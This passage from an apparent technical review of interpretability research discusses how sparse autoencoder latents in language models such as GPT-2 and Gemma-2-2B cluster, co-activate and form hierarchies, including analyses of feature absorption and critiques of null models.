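### Clusters and a ring of months from Wikipedia

For their main experiment, Prieto and colleagues used WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out prepositions and other very common words, and divided the text into records, each a line or paragraph. For every block of 20 consecutive records, they listed which of the 10,000 words appeared. This gave 1.6 million lists for training. The lists didn't record word order or how often a word appeared in the block.

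They then drew UMAP maps of the learned directions. To colour the maps, they used Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro to sort the 4,000 most frequent words into categories, then checked and refined the categories by hand. With 200 dimensions, the network produced clear clusters for categories such as verbs, proper names and sports. The science cluster had separate areas for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when the researchers added weight decay, a standard training technique that keeps weights small.

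As with the maps of latents, the match between position and meaning is better evidence than how tight the clusters look, so the maps are a poor guide to how much the clusters weaken. The clusters also appear with t-SNE and PaCMAP, another non-linear method. Prieto and colleagues measured the overlap between directions in the full space for two groups of words. As the network grew, the directions of the months became almost perpendicular, while those of the first ten Roman numerals, which are rarer, still overlapped and kept their order.

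The months form a ring in smaller autoencoders. January shares passages with December and February more often than with August, and the other months follow the same pattern. PCA on the months' entries in the word lists gives a ring before any training, as one would expect if the ring comes from word statistics. PCA on the months' learned directions in a network with 1,000 dimensions also gives a ring. "Christmas" and "summer" line up with the months they occur with.

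A linear decoder without ReLU recovered the months from this compressed layer with an $R^2$ of 0.98, where 1 means perfect recovery and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. No two months had perpendicular directions, so every pair overlapped. Prieto and colleagues call this combination of overlap and linear recovery "linear superposition". The overlap condition is easy to meet, since even directions 89 degrees apart satisfy it.

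### Bottleneck width and weight decay

The network can store the words in two ways, which differ in their sum of squared weights. If it relies on ReLU to filter interference, each word it represents needs a direction with a length of about 1, so the sum is about equal to the number of words. If it instead projects the data onto its $m$ main components, the sum is only $m$, because $W^\top W$ then has $m$ eigenvalues equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0. For 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the sum is about 10,000 with ReLU filtering and 200 with the projection. Weight decay penalises large weights, so it favours the projection, in which words that occur together have similar directions.

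To test how the number of dimensions matters, Prieto and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with artificial data for twelve "months", in which months close together in the year tended to be present together. They trained one network with ReLU and one without. The network without ReLU always projected the data onto the principal components. The network with ReLU did the same when it had fewer than six dimensions, and its directions formed a ring. With six to ten dimensions, it placed the months in opposite pairs and used ReLU to remove the negative interference. Six is the smallest number of dimensions that gives each pair its own. With twelve dimensions, each month had its own direction, so the network could store the months perfectly without a ring, even though the data were as cyclic as before.

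Weight decay has a different effect when the concepts are independent. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained almost the same kind of autoencoder on 1,000 uncorrelated artificial concepts. With strong weight decay, the network dropped most of them and represented only about as many as it had dimensions, with little overlap. It represented nearly all the concepts, in overlapping directions, when weight decay was weak or negative. So weight decay produces clusters only if the data contain correlations.

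### Words that depend on their context

Interference from other words can help the network restore a word. Prieto and colleagues found that the network barely restored "Beatles" when it was the only word in the list. In real passages, its $R^2$ was above 0.5, and the other words improved the result in 81 per cent of the passages that contained it. "Christmas" received a value of 0.2 on its own but came closer to 1 alongside words such as "December". When all twelve months were present, their effects on "Christmas" almost cancelled out, which prevented a false positive.

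This is more direct evidence of constructive interference than the researchers' count of words in linear superposition. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder could recover the 522 most frequent words with an $R^2$ of at least 0.5, and another 4,073 needed a non-linear decoder. But a linear decoder can also recover a word that has a dimension almost to itself, and in a network with 800 dimensions, those 522 words could each have one.

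Because the network relies on context, it can also place a word in the right cluster without storing it well. Words with an $R^2$ below 0.3 still formed clusters by meaning. The network had placed them along directions shared with the words around them before it had enough capacity to tell them apart. This is a reason not to treat a sensible neighbourhood in a map of a language model's latents as proof that the model represents each concept in it accurately.

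### From word lists to language models

The experiment shows that correlated data and compression are enough to make words with related meanings cluster. A dictionary cannot have created these clusters, because the experiment does not use one. The concepts are the words in the input, and their directions are the columns of $W$.

These results don't establish that the clusters in Claude 3 Sonnet arose in the same way. A language model represents much more than which words are present, and a block of 20 lines or paragraphs is far larger than a token. Larger blocks strengthen the shared structure and let a linear decoder recover more of the network's output. Prieto and colleagues still found clusters and a ring of weekdays with blocks half as long, taken from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They also found clusters and a ring of months in a two-layer transformer, but they had trained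 it to list every word that had appeared so far, which is much closer to compressing word lists than to predicting the next token.

Clusters can also come from shared effects on the output, as Bricken and colleagues suspected. In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined a transformer that predicts a taxi's next turn on random routes through Manhattan. They estimated a direction for each of 4,516 intersections and grouped the intersections by which moves are legal there. For 91 per cent of intersections, the direction was closer to its own group's average than to any other group's. Intersections in a group share the same legal next moves, but they don't occur together as "Beatles" and "Lennon" do, because a taxi is at only one intersection at a time. This arrangement also limits the damage from errors, because if the model confuses two intersections in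 the same group, its next move is still legal. Intersections close together on the map also had similar directions, but this relationship was weaker.

Overlap may cause errors when a task requires an unusual combination of concepts. In *Adversarial Concept Search*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the angles between concepts with the errors language models made when combining them, for example in recalling a fact in a particular language. The models failed more often when the concepts' directions were close together. Before measuring the angles, Lu and colleagues subtracted the average activation of each broad cluster of inputs, because differences between clusters would otherwise have dominated the result. The link with errors is a correlation, but it fits the two-word example, in which shared directions work well when the words appear together, as they usually do, but fail when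 one appears alone.

### Presence-coding and value-coding

Some networks develop rings and maps even though their inputs are uncorrelated. To explain this, Prieto and colleagues distinguish two kinds of feature. A presence-coding feature is a yes-or-no property, such as whether the current word is "cat", that a linear classifier can read from the activation. A value-coding feature is a number, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle, that a linear function of the activation can predict.

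One network learned to give the direction from one American city to another, such as north-west, for pairs drawn from the 1,000 largest. Each pair appeared only once in the data, so no two cities occurred together more often than any other two. A linear probe fitted to the coordinates of some cities still predicted the locations of the rest with an $R^2$ of 0.98. Latitude and longitude are useful for this task because the network can subtract one city's coordinates from another's. A second network learned to add whole numbers modulo 113, where the count returns to 0 after 112, and arranged the numbers in circles given by sines and cosines.

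Causal interventions confirmed that the networks used these values. When the researchers kept only the directions that carried the values and replaced everything else with its average, accuracy fell from 98 to 93 per cent for the cities and from 100 to 94 per cent for the additions. Removing only those directions reduced accuracy to 22 per cent for the cities and 3 per cent for the additions.

The distinction between presence-coding and value-coding features affects how to interpret the circles in language models. Some researchers consider these circles evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. Prieto and colleagues reply that twelve ordinary presence-coding features, each with one direction, can form a circle because of how they occur together. Value-coding features may be a more serious exception to the hypothesis. Doubling the activation for "French" can mean more French,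 but doubling a cosine gives the cosine of a different angle or a number outside the cosine's range.

Prieto and colleagues suggest checking whether a shape matches the co-activation of its features. A mismatch, as with the cities, points to value-coding. A match is harder to interpret, because a language model could learn the ring of months from the text and also use positions on it to calculate dates. The researchers leave open whether a presence-coding feature can have a value-coding part.

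## Latents that fire together in GPT-2 and Gemma 2

Latents may have neighbouring decoder directions because they fire on the same text. Li and colleagues checked this for a dictionary of Gemma-2-2B by sorting the latents once by when they fire and once by direction, then comparing the results.

Grouping latents by when they fire can give different results from grouping them by direction. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues proved in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) that even an autoencoder with perfect reconstruction can have two latents that share a direction and never fire together, or two with perpendicular directions that always fire together. For example, one latent for London could fire in news stories and another, with the same direction, in novels. The sparsity penalty discourages perpendicular latents that always fire together, because a single latent for the combination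 incurs a smaller penalty. A match between firing and direction is therefore an empirical finding, though the training objective makes some kinds of match more likely.

### Groups from 256-token blocks

The dictionary has about 16,000 latents and covers layer 12, near the middle of the model. On average, 41 latents fire on each token. Li and colleagues ran the model on 50,000 documents from The Pile, a public collection of web pages, code, scientific papers and other text. They took at most 1,024 tokens from each document and cut them into blocks of 256, which gives at most 200,000 blocks. For every pair of latents, they counted the blocks in which both had a value above 1 at some point.

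They computed affinity from these counts in five ways. In the table, $n_{11}$ is the number of blocks with both latents, $n_{00}$ is the number with neither, $n_A$ and $n_B$ are the numbers with each latent, and $N$ = 10,000 is the total number of blocks. The last three columns show values for invented pairs of latents.

| Measure | Formula | 100 and 100 blocks, 50 shared | 100 and 100 blocks, none shared | 10 and 5,000 blocks, 10 shared |
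|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple matching | $(n_{11}+n_{00})/N$ | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Jaccard | $n_{11}/(n_A+n_B-n_{11})$ | 0.33 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Dice | $2n_{11}/(n_A+n_B)$ | 0.50 | 0 | 0.004 |
| Overlap | $n_{11}/\min(n_A,n_B)$ | 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| Phi | correlation of the two yes-or-no variables | 0.49 | −0.01 | 0.03 |

Simple matching barely distinguishes related from unrelated latents when both are rare, because most of the score comes from blocks where neither fires. The overlap coefficient can be high just because one latent is frequent. A latent that fires in every block scores 1 with every other latent. Dice and Jaccard always rank pairs in the same order.

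Li and colleagues then applied spectral clustering, which treats the latents as a network with affinities as link strengths. It divides the latents into $k$ groups so as to keep the total link strength between groups low. The usual version rescales the affinity matrix by each latent's total affinity and takes the $k$ leading eigenvectors, which give every latent $k$ coordinates. A simpler algorithm then groups the latents by these coordinates. Because the researchers choose $k$ and the method puts every latent in a group, the existence of these groups is not by itself evidence of natural boundaries. In *HDBSCAN is Surprisingly Effective at Finding Interpretable Clusters*, by contrast, HDBSCAN left most of Gemma-2-2B's latents ungrouped.

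With $k$ = 2, one group was most active on code and mathematics and the other on English prose. With $k$ = 3, the prose group split into one for short messages and dialogue, such as chat and parliamentary proceedings, and one mainly for scientific papers. To describe the groups, Li and colleagues ran another 10,000 documents through the model. For each block, they found the group with the largest share of its latents firing and compared it with the document type recorded in The Pile. All five measures produced a group for code and mathematics.

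### Predicting the group from the direction

The groups looked compact on a t-SNE map of the decoder directions. Li and colleagues used two tests to check whether they were also compact in the full space.

For the first test, they ran spectral clustering again with the cosine similarity between decoder directions as the affinity. Each latent then had two labels, one from firing ($U$) and one from direction ($V$). The mutual information of the labels measures how much one reveals about the other:

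$$I(U,V) = \sum_{u,v} P(u,v)\,\ln\frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)P(v)},$$

where $P(u,v)$ is the share of latents with firing label $u$ and direction label $v$. Even unrelated labels share a little information by accident, so the adjusted version subtracts the amount expected by chance, $E[I]$, and rescales the result:

$$\mathrm{AMI} = \frac{I(U,V) - E[I]}{\tfrac12\big(H(U)+H(V)\big) - E[I]}.$$

$H$ is the entropy of each set of labels. The score is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones. As a null model, Li and colleagues shuffled the direction labels among the latents and recomputed the score. The real score was 954 standard deviations away from the shuffled scores.

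The second test used logistic regression, a linear classifier, to predict a latent's firing group from its decoder direction. The researchers fitted it to 80 per cent of the latents and tested it on the rest. They scored it by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies within each group, so that a classifier could not score well by always guessing the largest group. The null model replaced every decoder direction with a random Gaussian vector scaled to length 1. Accuracy was 74 standard deviations higher with the real directions than with the random ones. Phi gave the best match between firing and direction on both tests.

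These numbers show that the match is not an accident, but they are a poor measure of how close it is. With 16,384 latents, the scores for shuffled labels hardly vary, so a moderate match can be hundreds of standard deviations from chance. If both sortings produced two equal groups, a score 954 standard deviations above the shuffled average would require the labels to agree for only about 64 per cent of latents, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The adjusted mutual information would be about 0.06.

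Shuffling also treats the latents as independent evidence. Because of feature splitting, a dictionary can contain a dozen near-copies of one latent, with similar directions and topics. A null model that shuffled whole families of latents would have more spread, so the observed result would be fewer standard deviations from chance.

### What a fairer null model would need

Both null models remove every connection between a latent's direction and when it fires. Rejecting them shows that some connection exists, but it could come from the topics of the text, the model or the dictionary.

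Gaussian directions may be too weak a baseline, because they spread out evenly and real decoder directions do not. Li and colleagues found that the eigenvalues of the decoder directions' covariance matrix fall roughly as a power law. The slope was −0.47 in layer 12, compared with −0.24 in layer 0 and −0.25 in layer 24. The decline was much steeper for the decoder directions than for the model's activations. Random directions with the same covariance as the decoder directions would therefore resemble them more closely.

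For these two tests, however, matching the covariance would change little. The shuffled-label test keeps the real directions, so it already has the right covariance. In the regression test, matching the covariance would mean stretching and rotating an even Gaussian cloud. Logistic regression can undo this by adjusting its weights, apart from small effects of regularisation and of scaling the vectors to length 1. The directions would still be unrelated to when the latents fire, so accuracy would stay near chance.

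Covariance matters much more if the random latents can fire. A latent fires when the activation has a large enough dot product with its encoder vector, which often points in a similar direction to its decoder vector. Suppose activations have a variance of 100 along an axis from prose to code, and 1 in every perpendicular direction. Two latents have encoder vectors of length 1, each with a component of 0.2 along this axis, and the remaining parts of the two vectors are perpendicular to each other. The cosine between the vectors is only 0.04, but the correlation between their dot products with the activation is 4/4.96, or about 0.81. If one of the components is −0.2 instead, the correlation is −0.81. Such random latents would form a code group and a prose group, and a linear classifier could predict a latent's group from the sign of its component along the axis.

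A stricter null model would draw random directions with a realistic covariance, let each one fire whenever the activation points far enough along it, and recount the co-occurrences. If these random latents matched their groups as well as the learned ones do, the result would be evidence of a broad axis in the model's activations, not of any finer organisation among thousands of concepts. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) proposes a similar change for experiments that perturb a model's activations and measure how much the output changes. It proposes replacing the evenly spread random directions of earlier work with differences between random activations that have the covariance of real ones.

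Researchers could control for topic by repeating both tests on code documents alone. If a match disappeared, it would have come from the contrast between code and prose.

Another result from Li and colleagues suggests that which latents fire together depends partly on the model. Latents with more similar decoder directions had higher phi coefficients, but the relation was weaker in layer 0 than in layer 12. The text was the same for both layers, so it cannot explain the difference alone. In layer 0, many latents respond to single words. By layer 12, the model has combined each token with its context, so latents can more easily respond to the kind of document.

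To measure clustering, Li and colleagues reduced the decoder directions to 100 principal components, estimated the entropy of their distribution and compared it with that of a Gaussian with the same covariance. The directions had lower entropy, especially in the middle layers, which suggests clustering that the covariance doesn't explain. The size of the gap is uncertain because entropy is hard to estimate in 100 dimensions and the published formula for the Gaussian's entropy lacks a factor of ½ before the sum of the log eigenvalues.

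### The search for parallelograms

Li and colleagues also looked for much finer structure. In older word embeddings, which assign one vector to each word, the step from "man" to "woman" is roughly the same as the step from "king" to "queen", so the four words form a parallelogram. If latents had this structure, the difference between two directions would represent a relation such as "female version of". The researchers computed the difference between every pair of decoder directions and clustered these differences. A cluster of equal differences would give parallelograms. Scaling all differences to the same length before clustering would instead give trapezoids, which have only one pair of parallel sides.

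The search found mostly noise. To find out why, Li and colleagues examined the model's activations for word pairs with known relations, such as Austria and Vienna, or Switzerland and Bern. These did not form good parallelograms either. When they applied PCA to the differences between activations, the first component mainly reflected how much the words differed in length. "Switzerland" is much longer than "Austria", and this distorted the parallelogram.

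They removed word length and similar distractions with linear discriminant analysis (LDA). LDA takes pairs labeled by relation and keeps the directions in which different relations are far apart compared with the spread within each relation. After this projection, the clusters of differences were tighter and the parallelograms much better.

LDA uses the labels, so some of this improvement is guaranteed. For example, four differences might have two coordinates each, the first for the relation and the second for word length. Two country–capital pairs are at (1, 4) and (1, −3), and two pairs from another relation are at (−1, 5) and (−1, −2). LDA keeps the first coordinate, which puts the country–capital pairs at 1 and the others at −1, in two perfect clusters. If we swap the labels so that (1, 4) and (−1, 5) form one relation and (1, −3) and (−1, −2) the other, LDA keeps the sum of the first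 coordinate and twice the second. This puts the first relation at 9 and the second at −5, so the clusters are again perfect even though the labels are wrong.

The problem is worse in high dimensions, because LDA can usually separate any labelling perfectly when there are fewer pairs than dimensions. Fitting the projection to some pairs and testing it on others would give good evidence, as would comparing the result with shuffled labels. Li and colleagues report that separation was easier in layer 12 than in an early layer, which overfitting alone would not obviously explain. The finding about word length is also more reliable, because PCA does not use the labels.

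The clearer parallelograms were in activations, not among latents, but the preprint's conclusion lists parallelograms as a structure that the latents have. The published version has more careful wording, that they "may be revealed" by removing distracting directions.

### Clusters from single tokens

*Compositionality and Ambiguity* (Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, 2024) counts two latents as co-occurring only if they fire on the same token, because it studies latents that contribute to the same activation. Counting co-occurrence within blocks of 256 tokens can also link latents that respond to quite different words on the same topic. The paper uses dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 small, including seven for layer 8 of GPT-2 small that range in size from 768 to 49,152 latents. For GPT-2 small, a latent counts as firing if its value is above 1.5.

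A few latents fired on a very large share of tokens, so raw counts would have linked them to almost every other latent. Clarke and colleagues therefore used Jaccard similarity as the strength of each link. This still left a huge number of weak links, so they removed all links below a cutoff, which they raised until the largest connected cluster had no more than 200 latents. Many latents ended up with no links. For each remaining cluster of interest, they collected tokens on which its latents fired, recorded the latents' values on each token, and used PCA to plot the tokens by these values. Each point in these plots is a token, rather than a latent as in Anthropic's maps.

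One cluster from layer 0 of GPT-2 small contains eight latents for the days of the week. Seven of them each respond to one day, and the eighth is a hub linked to the others. The cluster shows that the hub fires alongside the latent for whichever day is present when the day's token has no leading space. GPT-2 has separate tokens for "Monday" with and without that space. On its own, the hub looks like a second latent for Tuesday, and a researcher who looked only at the texts that activate it most strongly would probably miss its role.

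On the second and third principal components, the days lie in calendar order around several concentric rings, one of which holds the tokens without a space. The plot uses the latents' values, not their decoder directions, so it cannot show whether the directions encode this order, as Clarke and colleagues suggest they do. If every latent fired only on its own day, and all seven days had equal values and frequencies, the seven groups of tokens would be equally far apart and nothing in the data would lead PCA to put them in order. Calendar order is one of 360 possible circular orders, so it is unlikely to have appeared by chance. It might come from latents firing weakly on neighbouring days.

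The months form a similar cluster with a hub, but May is missing from the cluster. The dictionary has a latent for May, but it has no strong links to any other latent.

A cluster of five latents in layer 8 of GPT-2 small fires in social media URLs, on the random-looking characters after "twitter.com/". Four of the latents are most active at different distances from the start of this string, and PCA sorts the tokens by that distance. The fifth responds mainly to lower-case letters. Because the PCA plot separates neighbouring positions in strings of about ten characters, the latents may together encode position. The researchers had not yet measured how accurately position can be recovered from them.

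### Composition and ambiguity

Clarke and colleagues think that latents co-activate for two main reasons. One is composition, in which several latents each supply part of a meaning. For example, a cluster in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B responds to "of" in phrases about quantities. Its hub latent fires in every case, and other latents respond to "one of", "some of" and "all of". The "some of" latent is stronger than the "all of" latent in phrases such as "many of", and weaker in "almost all of". The latents' relative values therefore carry information that would be lost by recording only whether each one fired.

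The other reason latents fire together is ambiguity. Five latents in GPT-2 small distinguish uses of "how" in questions ("How did you guys meet?"), for degree ("how difficult this issue is") and for manner ("guidelines on how doctors can…"). Clear cases mostly activate the latents for one use. When the use is unclear, as in "how I train you", which could belong to a question or a statement, the activity is divided among several. A cluster in Gemma-2-2B behaves similarly for possessives, with latents for named people or groups, generic people such as "plaintiffs", and things.

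Clarke and colleagues suggest that these mixtures may represent the model's uncertainty about which reading is right. Their evidence is that the texts between the clear cases look ambiguous to a human reader. A stronger test would be a causal intervention that reduces the value of one latent and checks whether the model's next-word predictions shift towards the other reading. Such a shift would show that the model uses the mixture as they propose.

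The researchers found their examples by looking through clusters for interpretable ones, so the examples do not show how common such clusters are. Clusters in Gemma-2-2B tended to be harder to interpret than those in GPT-2 small, and the most active latents on a cluster's tokens were more often outside the cluster. How much one misses by studying latents individually is also somewhat uncertain. Clarke (2024) argued in a talk, *Features that Fire Together Wire Together*, that only a subset of these groups can be understood that way. According to the post, published two months later, latents remain largely interpretable on their own, with exceptions such as the weekday hub.

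### Fewer and smaller clusters in wider dictionaries

As dictionaries grew, clusters became smaller and a lower share of latents belonged to a cluster, although this share eventually levelled off. Clarke and colleagues' explanation is that a small dictionary might have separate latents for "red" and "circle", which must fire together on a red circle, while a larger dictionary has room for a "red circle" latent. On this account, some composition results from the dictionary's size. The latents for positions in a web address could be an example, since a larger dictionary might have one latent per position.

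The average rate of co-activation also fell, but this would happen even if latents became no more independent. In GPT-2 small, the number of latents that fire on a token levels off at about 30, which makes 435 pairs. Doubling the width then roughly quadruples the number of possible pairs while the number firing together on each token stays the same, so the average pair fires together about a quarter as often. It is more informative to compare each pair's rate with the rate expected if its latents fired independently. If latents $i$ and $j$ fire on shares $p_i$ and $p_j$ of all tokens, the expected rate is $p_i p_j$. Many pairs fired together less often than this. Some fired together more often, and these became rarer as the dictionary grew.

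The cluster sizes are harder to compare. The limit of 200 latents applied to every dictionary, so the Jaccard cutoff could differ between widths. A fixed cutoff would show more clearly how much of the decline comes from the latents themselves.

The number of active latents per token matters as well as width. In Gemma-2-2B, clusters were also smaller in dictionaries where fewer latents were active. The standard dictionary for layer 12 has about 80 active latents per token. In one with 22, the cluster for quantities had more distinct categories and relied less on mixtures. Ambiguity might behave differently from composition, because several meanings of a word would still need to fire on a pun. This could hold even if splitting gave more of those meanings their own latents.

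### Window, threshold and very frequent latents

The choice of window can reverse a result. Suppose latents for Monday and Tuesday each fire in 100 of 10,000 blocks, on one token per block, and 50 blocks contain both. Their phi is 0.49 when counted by block. Counted by token, they never fire together, so their phi is very slightly negative. Day latents can still belong to the same cluster in Clarke and colleagues' method, because each is linked to the hub. Such a cluster mixes direct and indirect relations, which methods such as Ising couplings try to separate.

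Long windows also make unrelated latents more likely to co-occur. In Li and colleagues' dictionary, the average latent fires on one token in 400, so if it fired at random, it would fire at least once in nearly half of all blocks. Real latents tend to fire in bursts, so the actual share is lower.

The number and size of the groups depend on the grouping method as much as on the window. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, also counted co-activation at single positions, in Geneformer, a model that processes the activity of genes in cells. Grouping the latents with mutual information and an algorithm that divides a network into communities gave only six to twelve groups per layer, which covered at least 96 per cent of the live latents. One group was for the cell cycle and another for immune signalling. Clarke and colleagues'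 strict cutoff instead produced small clusters and many isolated latents. The two studies also used different models and data, which may explain part of the difference.

A high firing threshold removes noise, but it can also remove the mixtures that Clarke and colleagues interpret as ambiguity. If two latents each have a value of 1.4 on an ambiguous "how", both count as firing at Li and colleagues' threshold of 1, but neither does at 1.5. A fixed threshold is also stricter for latents whose values are usually small. Repeating the analysis at several thresholds, or setting each latent's threshold relative to its typical value, would show whether a cluster depends on the threshold.

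Very frequent latents can distort the network of links. In Gemma-2-2B, many latents fired together on the special token that marks the start of a text. These strong links pushed the cutoff so high that Clarke and colleagues had to recount without special tokens. In GPT-2 small, the latents that had the most links before weak links were removed had directions similar to the model's vectors for position in the text. Such latents may be useful to the model, but we can learn little about either latent from a link between one of them and a latent for a topic.

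Some relations between concepts will not appear in co-activation at any window or threshold, because the dictionary has removed them. *Broken Latents* describes a toy model in which a specific concept never occurs without a more general one. After training, the latent for the general concept fired only when the specific concept was absent, so the two latents never fired together. Clarke and colleagues suspect a related effect in a Gemma-2-2B cluster for number words, which covers "two" to "ten" but not "one". They trained a linear classifier to detect the words "one" to "ten" in the activations. The latent closest to the classifier's direction was the latent for "one", which rarely fired with the others.

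## How general and specific concepts are divided among latents

The missing latent for "one" matters more when researchers arrange latents in a tree, with a general latent such as "galaxies" above specific ones such as "spiral galaxies". The dictionary's size and sparsity penalty influence which latents exist and when they fire, so such a tree is not purely a record of how the model organises its concepts.

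One kind of tree links latents from dictionaries of different sizes. For example, a single latent for San Francisco in a small dictionary becomes eleven in a large one, which is called feature splitting. Another kind links general and specific latents in the same dictionary that fire on the same text.

### Feature families

O'Neill, Wu and colleagues looked for trees of latents within a single dictionary, which they called feature families, in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). They trained TopK autoencoders on 272,000 abstracts of astronomy papers and, separately, on 153,000 abstracts of machine learning papers. An OpenAI model had turned each abstract into a single vector, so two latents that fire on the same vector fire on the same abstract.

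They kept only latents whose firing a language model could predict well from a short description. For every pair, they counted the abstracts in which both latents fire, $C_{ij}$, and divided by the number in which latent $i$ fires, $f_i$:

$$C^{norm}_{ij} = \frac{C_{ij}}{f_i + \epsilon}.$$

The constant $\epsilon$ is tiny, so this is the share of the abstracts in which latent $i$ fires where $j$ fires too. O'Neill and colleagues removed links below 0.1 and built a maximum spanning tree, which connects the latents without loops and keeps the largest possible total weight. They pointed each link from the more frequent latent to the less frequent one. A family consists of a latent with no incoming link and all the latents below it. To find finer families, they removed the parents and repeated the procedure.

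For example, a "galaxies" latent might fire in 1,000 abstracts, a "spiral galaxies" latent in 100, and a "dwarf galaxies" latent in 50. "Galaxies" also fires in all 100 of the "spiral galaxies" abstracts and 40 of the "dwarf galaxies" abstracts, while the two specific latents fire together in only 5. The specific latents have links of 1 and 0.8 to "galaxies" but at most 0.1 to each other, so the tree puts both under "galaxies".

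The procedure produces a tree from any set of linked latents, because a spanning tree has no loops and frequency alone decides which latent is the parent. Better evidence for a hierarchy is that children often fire with their parent but rarely with one another. On O'Neill and colleagues' measure, children typically overlapped with their parent 7 to 12 times as much as with one another in astronomy, but only 1.2 to 3.5 times as much in machine learning.

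Frequency can also produce a high ratio. Suppose one latent fires in 20 per cent of abstracts and two others in 2 per cent each, all independently. The links to the frequent latent have a weight of 0.2, above the cutoff. The frequent latent fires with each of the others in 0.4 per cent of abstracts, ten times as often as those two fire together. The average latent in the smallest dictionary fires in only about 0.5 per cent of abstracts, so this should affect only links to very frequent latents. Shuffling each latent's firing across abstracts would show how many families arise by chance.

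### Why a general latent falls silent

A co-occurrence graph can place a general latent above a specific one only if both fire. The sparsity penalty discourages this. Suppose a model represents a parent concept, "animal", along a unit vector $p$ and a child concept, "dog", along a perpendicular unit vector $c$. The child never appears alone, so the activation is either $p$ or $p + c$. A dictionary with two latents can reconstruct both perfectly in either of these ways:

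| Activation | One latent per concept | Child latent with a merged direction |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ | parent latent at 1, penalty 1 | parent latent at 1, penalty 1 |
| $p + c$ | both latents at 1, penalty 2 | child latent at $\sqrt{2}$, penalty 1.41 |

In the last column, the child latent points along $(p+c)/\sqrt{2}$, so it reconstructs $p + c$ by itself. The parent latent must then be inactive whenever the child is present. An encoder vector of $p - c$ achieves this, because its dot product is 1 with $p$ and 0 with $p + c$. Reconstruction is perfect in both columns, so the loss favours the merged direction.

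*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) named this effect absorption and proved that it lowers the loss. The proof lets the merged direction have a length of $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty on $p + c$ falls from 2 to 1. Many autoencoders fix the length at 1, since otherwise the network could reduce the penalty by lengthening its directions and shrinking its values. With unit length, the penalty falls from 2 to $\sqrt{2}$, so the conclusion still holds.

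Absorption changes both usual measures of how two latents are related. Suppose the parent concept is present in 25 per cent of inputs and the child in 5 per cent.

| | Cosine of the directions | Phi coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| The two concepts | 0 | 0.40 |
| The two latents | 0.71 | −0.11 |

The latents look like two similar alternatives that exclude each other. The concepts themselves have perpendicular directions and often occur together.

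The toy model from *Broken Latents* reached this solution in training. Chanin and colleagues ran it with four perpendicular concepts, four latents and the frequencies above. The two unrelated concepts still got a clean latent each. When all four concepts were independent, every concept got its own clean latent.

Merging can also happen without a hierarchy if the dictionary has spare latents. Two independent concepts can occur in three combinations (either one alone, or both), so coding each combination with a single latent takes three latents. *Broken Latents* describes an autoencoder with eight latents for four independent concepts that learned a latent for one pair. A parent and child occur in only two combinations (the parent alone, or both), so absorption needs no extra latents.

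### Attempts to prevent absorption

An absorbed parent latent must have an encoder vector, $p - c$, that differs from its decoder direction, $p$. A tied autoencoder uses the same vectors for both, so it avoided absorption in the toy experiments, provided it had at least as many latents as concepts. With five latents for 20 concepts, it failed. In one test, a parent concept too weak to get its own latent always accompanied two stronger concepts, and the latents for those two each included part of the parent. Tied autoencoders trained on Gemma-2-2B also showed signs of mixing.

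Matryoshka autoencoders build a hierarchy into training. A small set of latents must reconstruct the activation on its own, then a larger set that includes the first must do the same, and so on. The hope is that the smallest set has room only for general concepts and learns them cleanly. *Broken Latents* tests this with an autoencoder that has a single latent. The parent concept was present in 30 per cent of inputs, and each of its two child concepts was present in 40 per cent of those. The latent mixed all three concepts.

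This happens because, if the latent fires at a constant strength whenever the parent is present, the best vector for it to add is the average activation in those cases, $p + 0.4c_1 + 0.4c_2$. That vector has a cosine of 0.87 with the parent. The problem should be milder when each child is rare compared with its parent, as "dog" may be compared with "animal". The experiment casts doubt on the assumption behind Matryoshka autoencoders, but it does not measure how well they work on a language model.

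### The missing "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in real models using the first letter of a word, a concept for which the correct label is always known. They prompted Gemma-2-2B to name the first letters of words and trained a linear classifier for each letter on the model's activations. They compared each classifier with the most similar latent in Gemma Scope, a public collection of dictionaries from Google DeepMind. No dictionary's latents matched the classifiers' accuracy.

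One dictionary for layer 3 has a latent that seems to respond to words starting with S. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, is 0.81 out of 1. But it does not fire on "short". A latent for the word "short" fires instead, about five times as strongly as the S latent does when active. The "short" latent's cosine with a classifier for words starting with S is 0.12, about a fifth of the S latent's, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction as the S latent would.

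A causal intervention confirmed this. Setting the "short" latent to zero damaged the model's ability to name the letter far more than zeroing any other latent. When the researchers first removed the part of the latent along the classifier's direction, zeroing it no longer had a significant effect. So the model was using letter information that the dictionary had stored in a latent for one word.

A cosine of 0.12 is much lower than the 0.71 in the worked example, but unequal strengths could explain this. If the part specific to the word is eight times as strong as the letter part, the sparsity penalty is 9 with separate latents and $\sqrt{65}$, or about 8.06, with a merged latent. Merging still removes almost all of the penalty from the parent latent, and the merged direction has a cosine of 0.12 with the parent. On a map of decoder directions, such a child might be far from its parent.

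Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The rate was higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. Absorption also occurred in dictionaries for Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B, including TopK ones. TopK dictionaries have no L1 penalty, but merging can still free one of their $k$ active latents. The reported rates are probably underestimates, because the researchers counted only cases in which the letter's own latents did not activate at all and a single other latent had by far the largest effect.

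These results make it hard to compare trees across dictionary sizes. A wider dictionary has more specific latents but also more exceptions in its general ones, so a tree built from co-activation could lose branches even though the model is the same. This may partly explain why Clarke and colleagues found smaller clusters in wider dictionaries.

### New latents and finer versions of old ones

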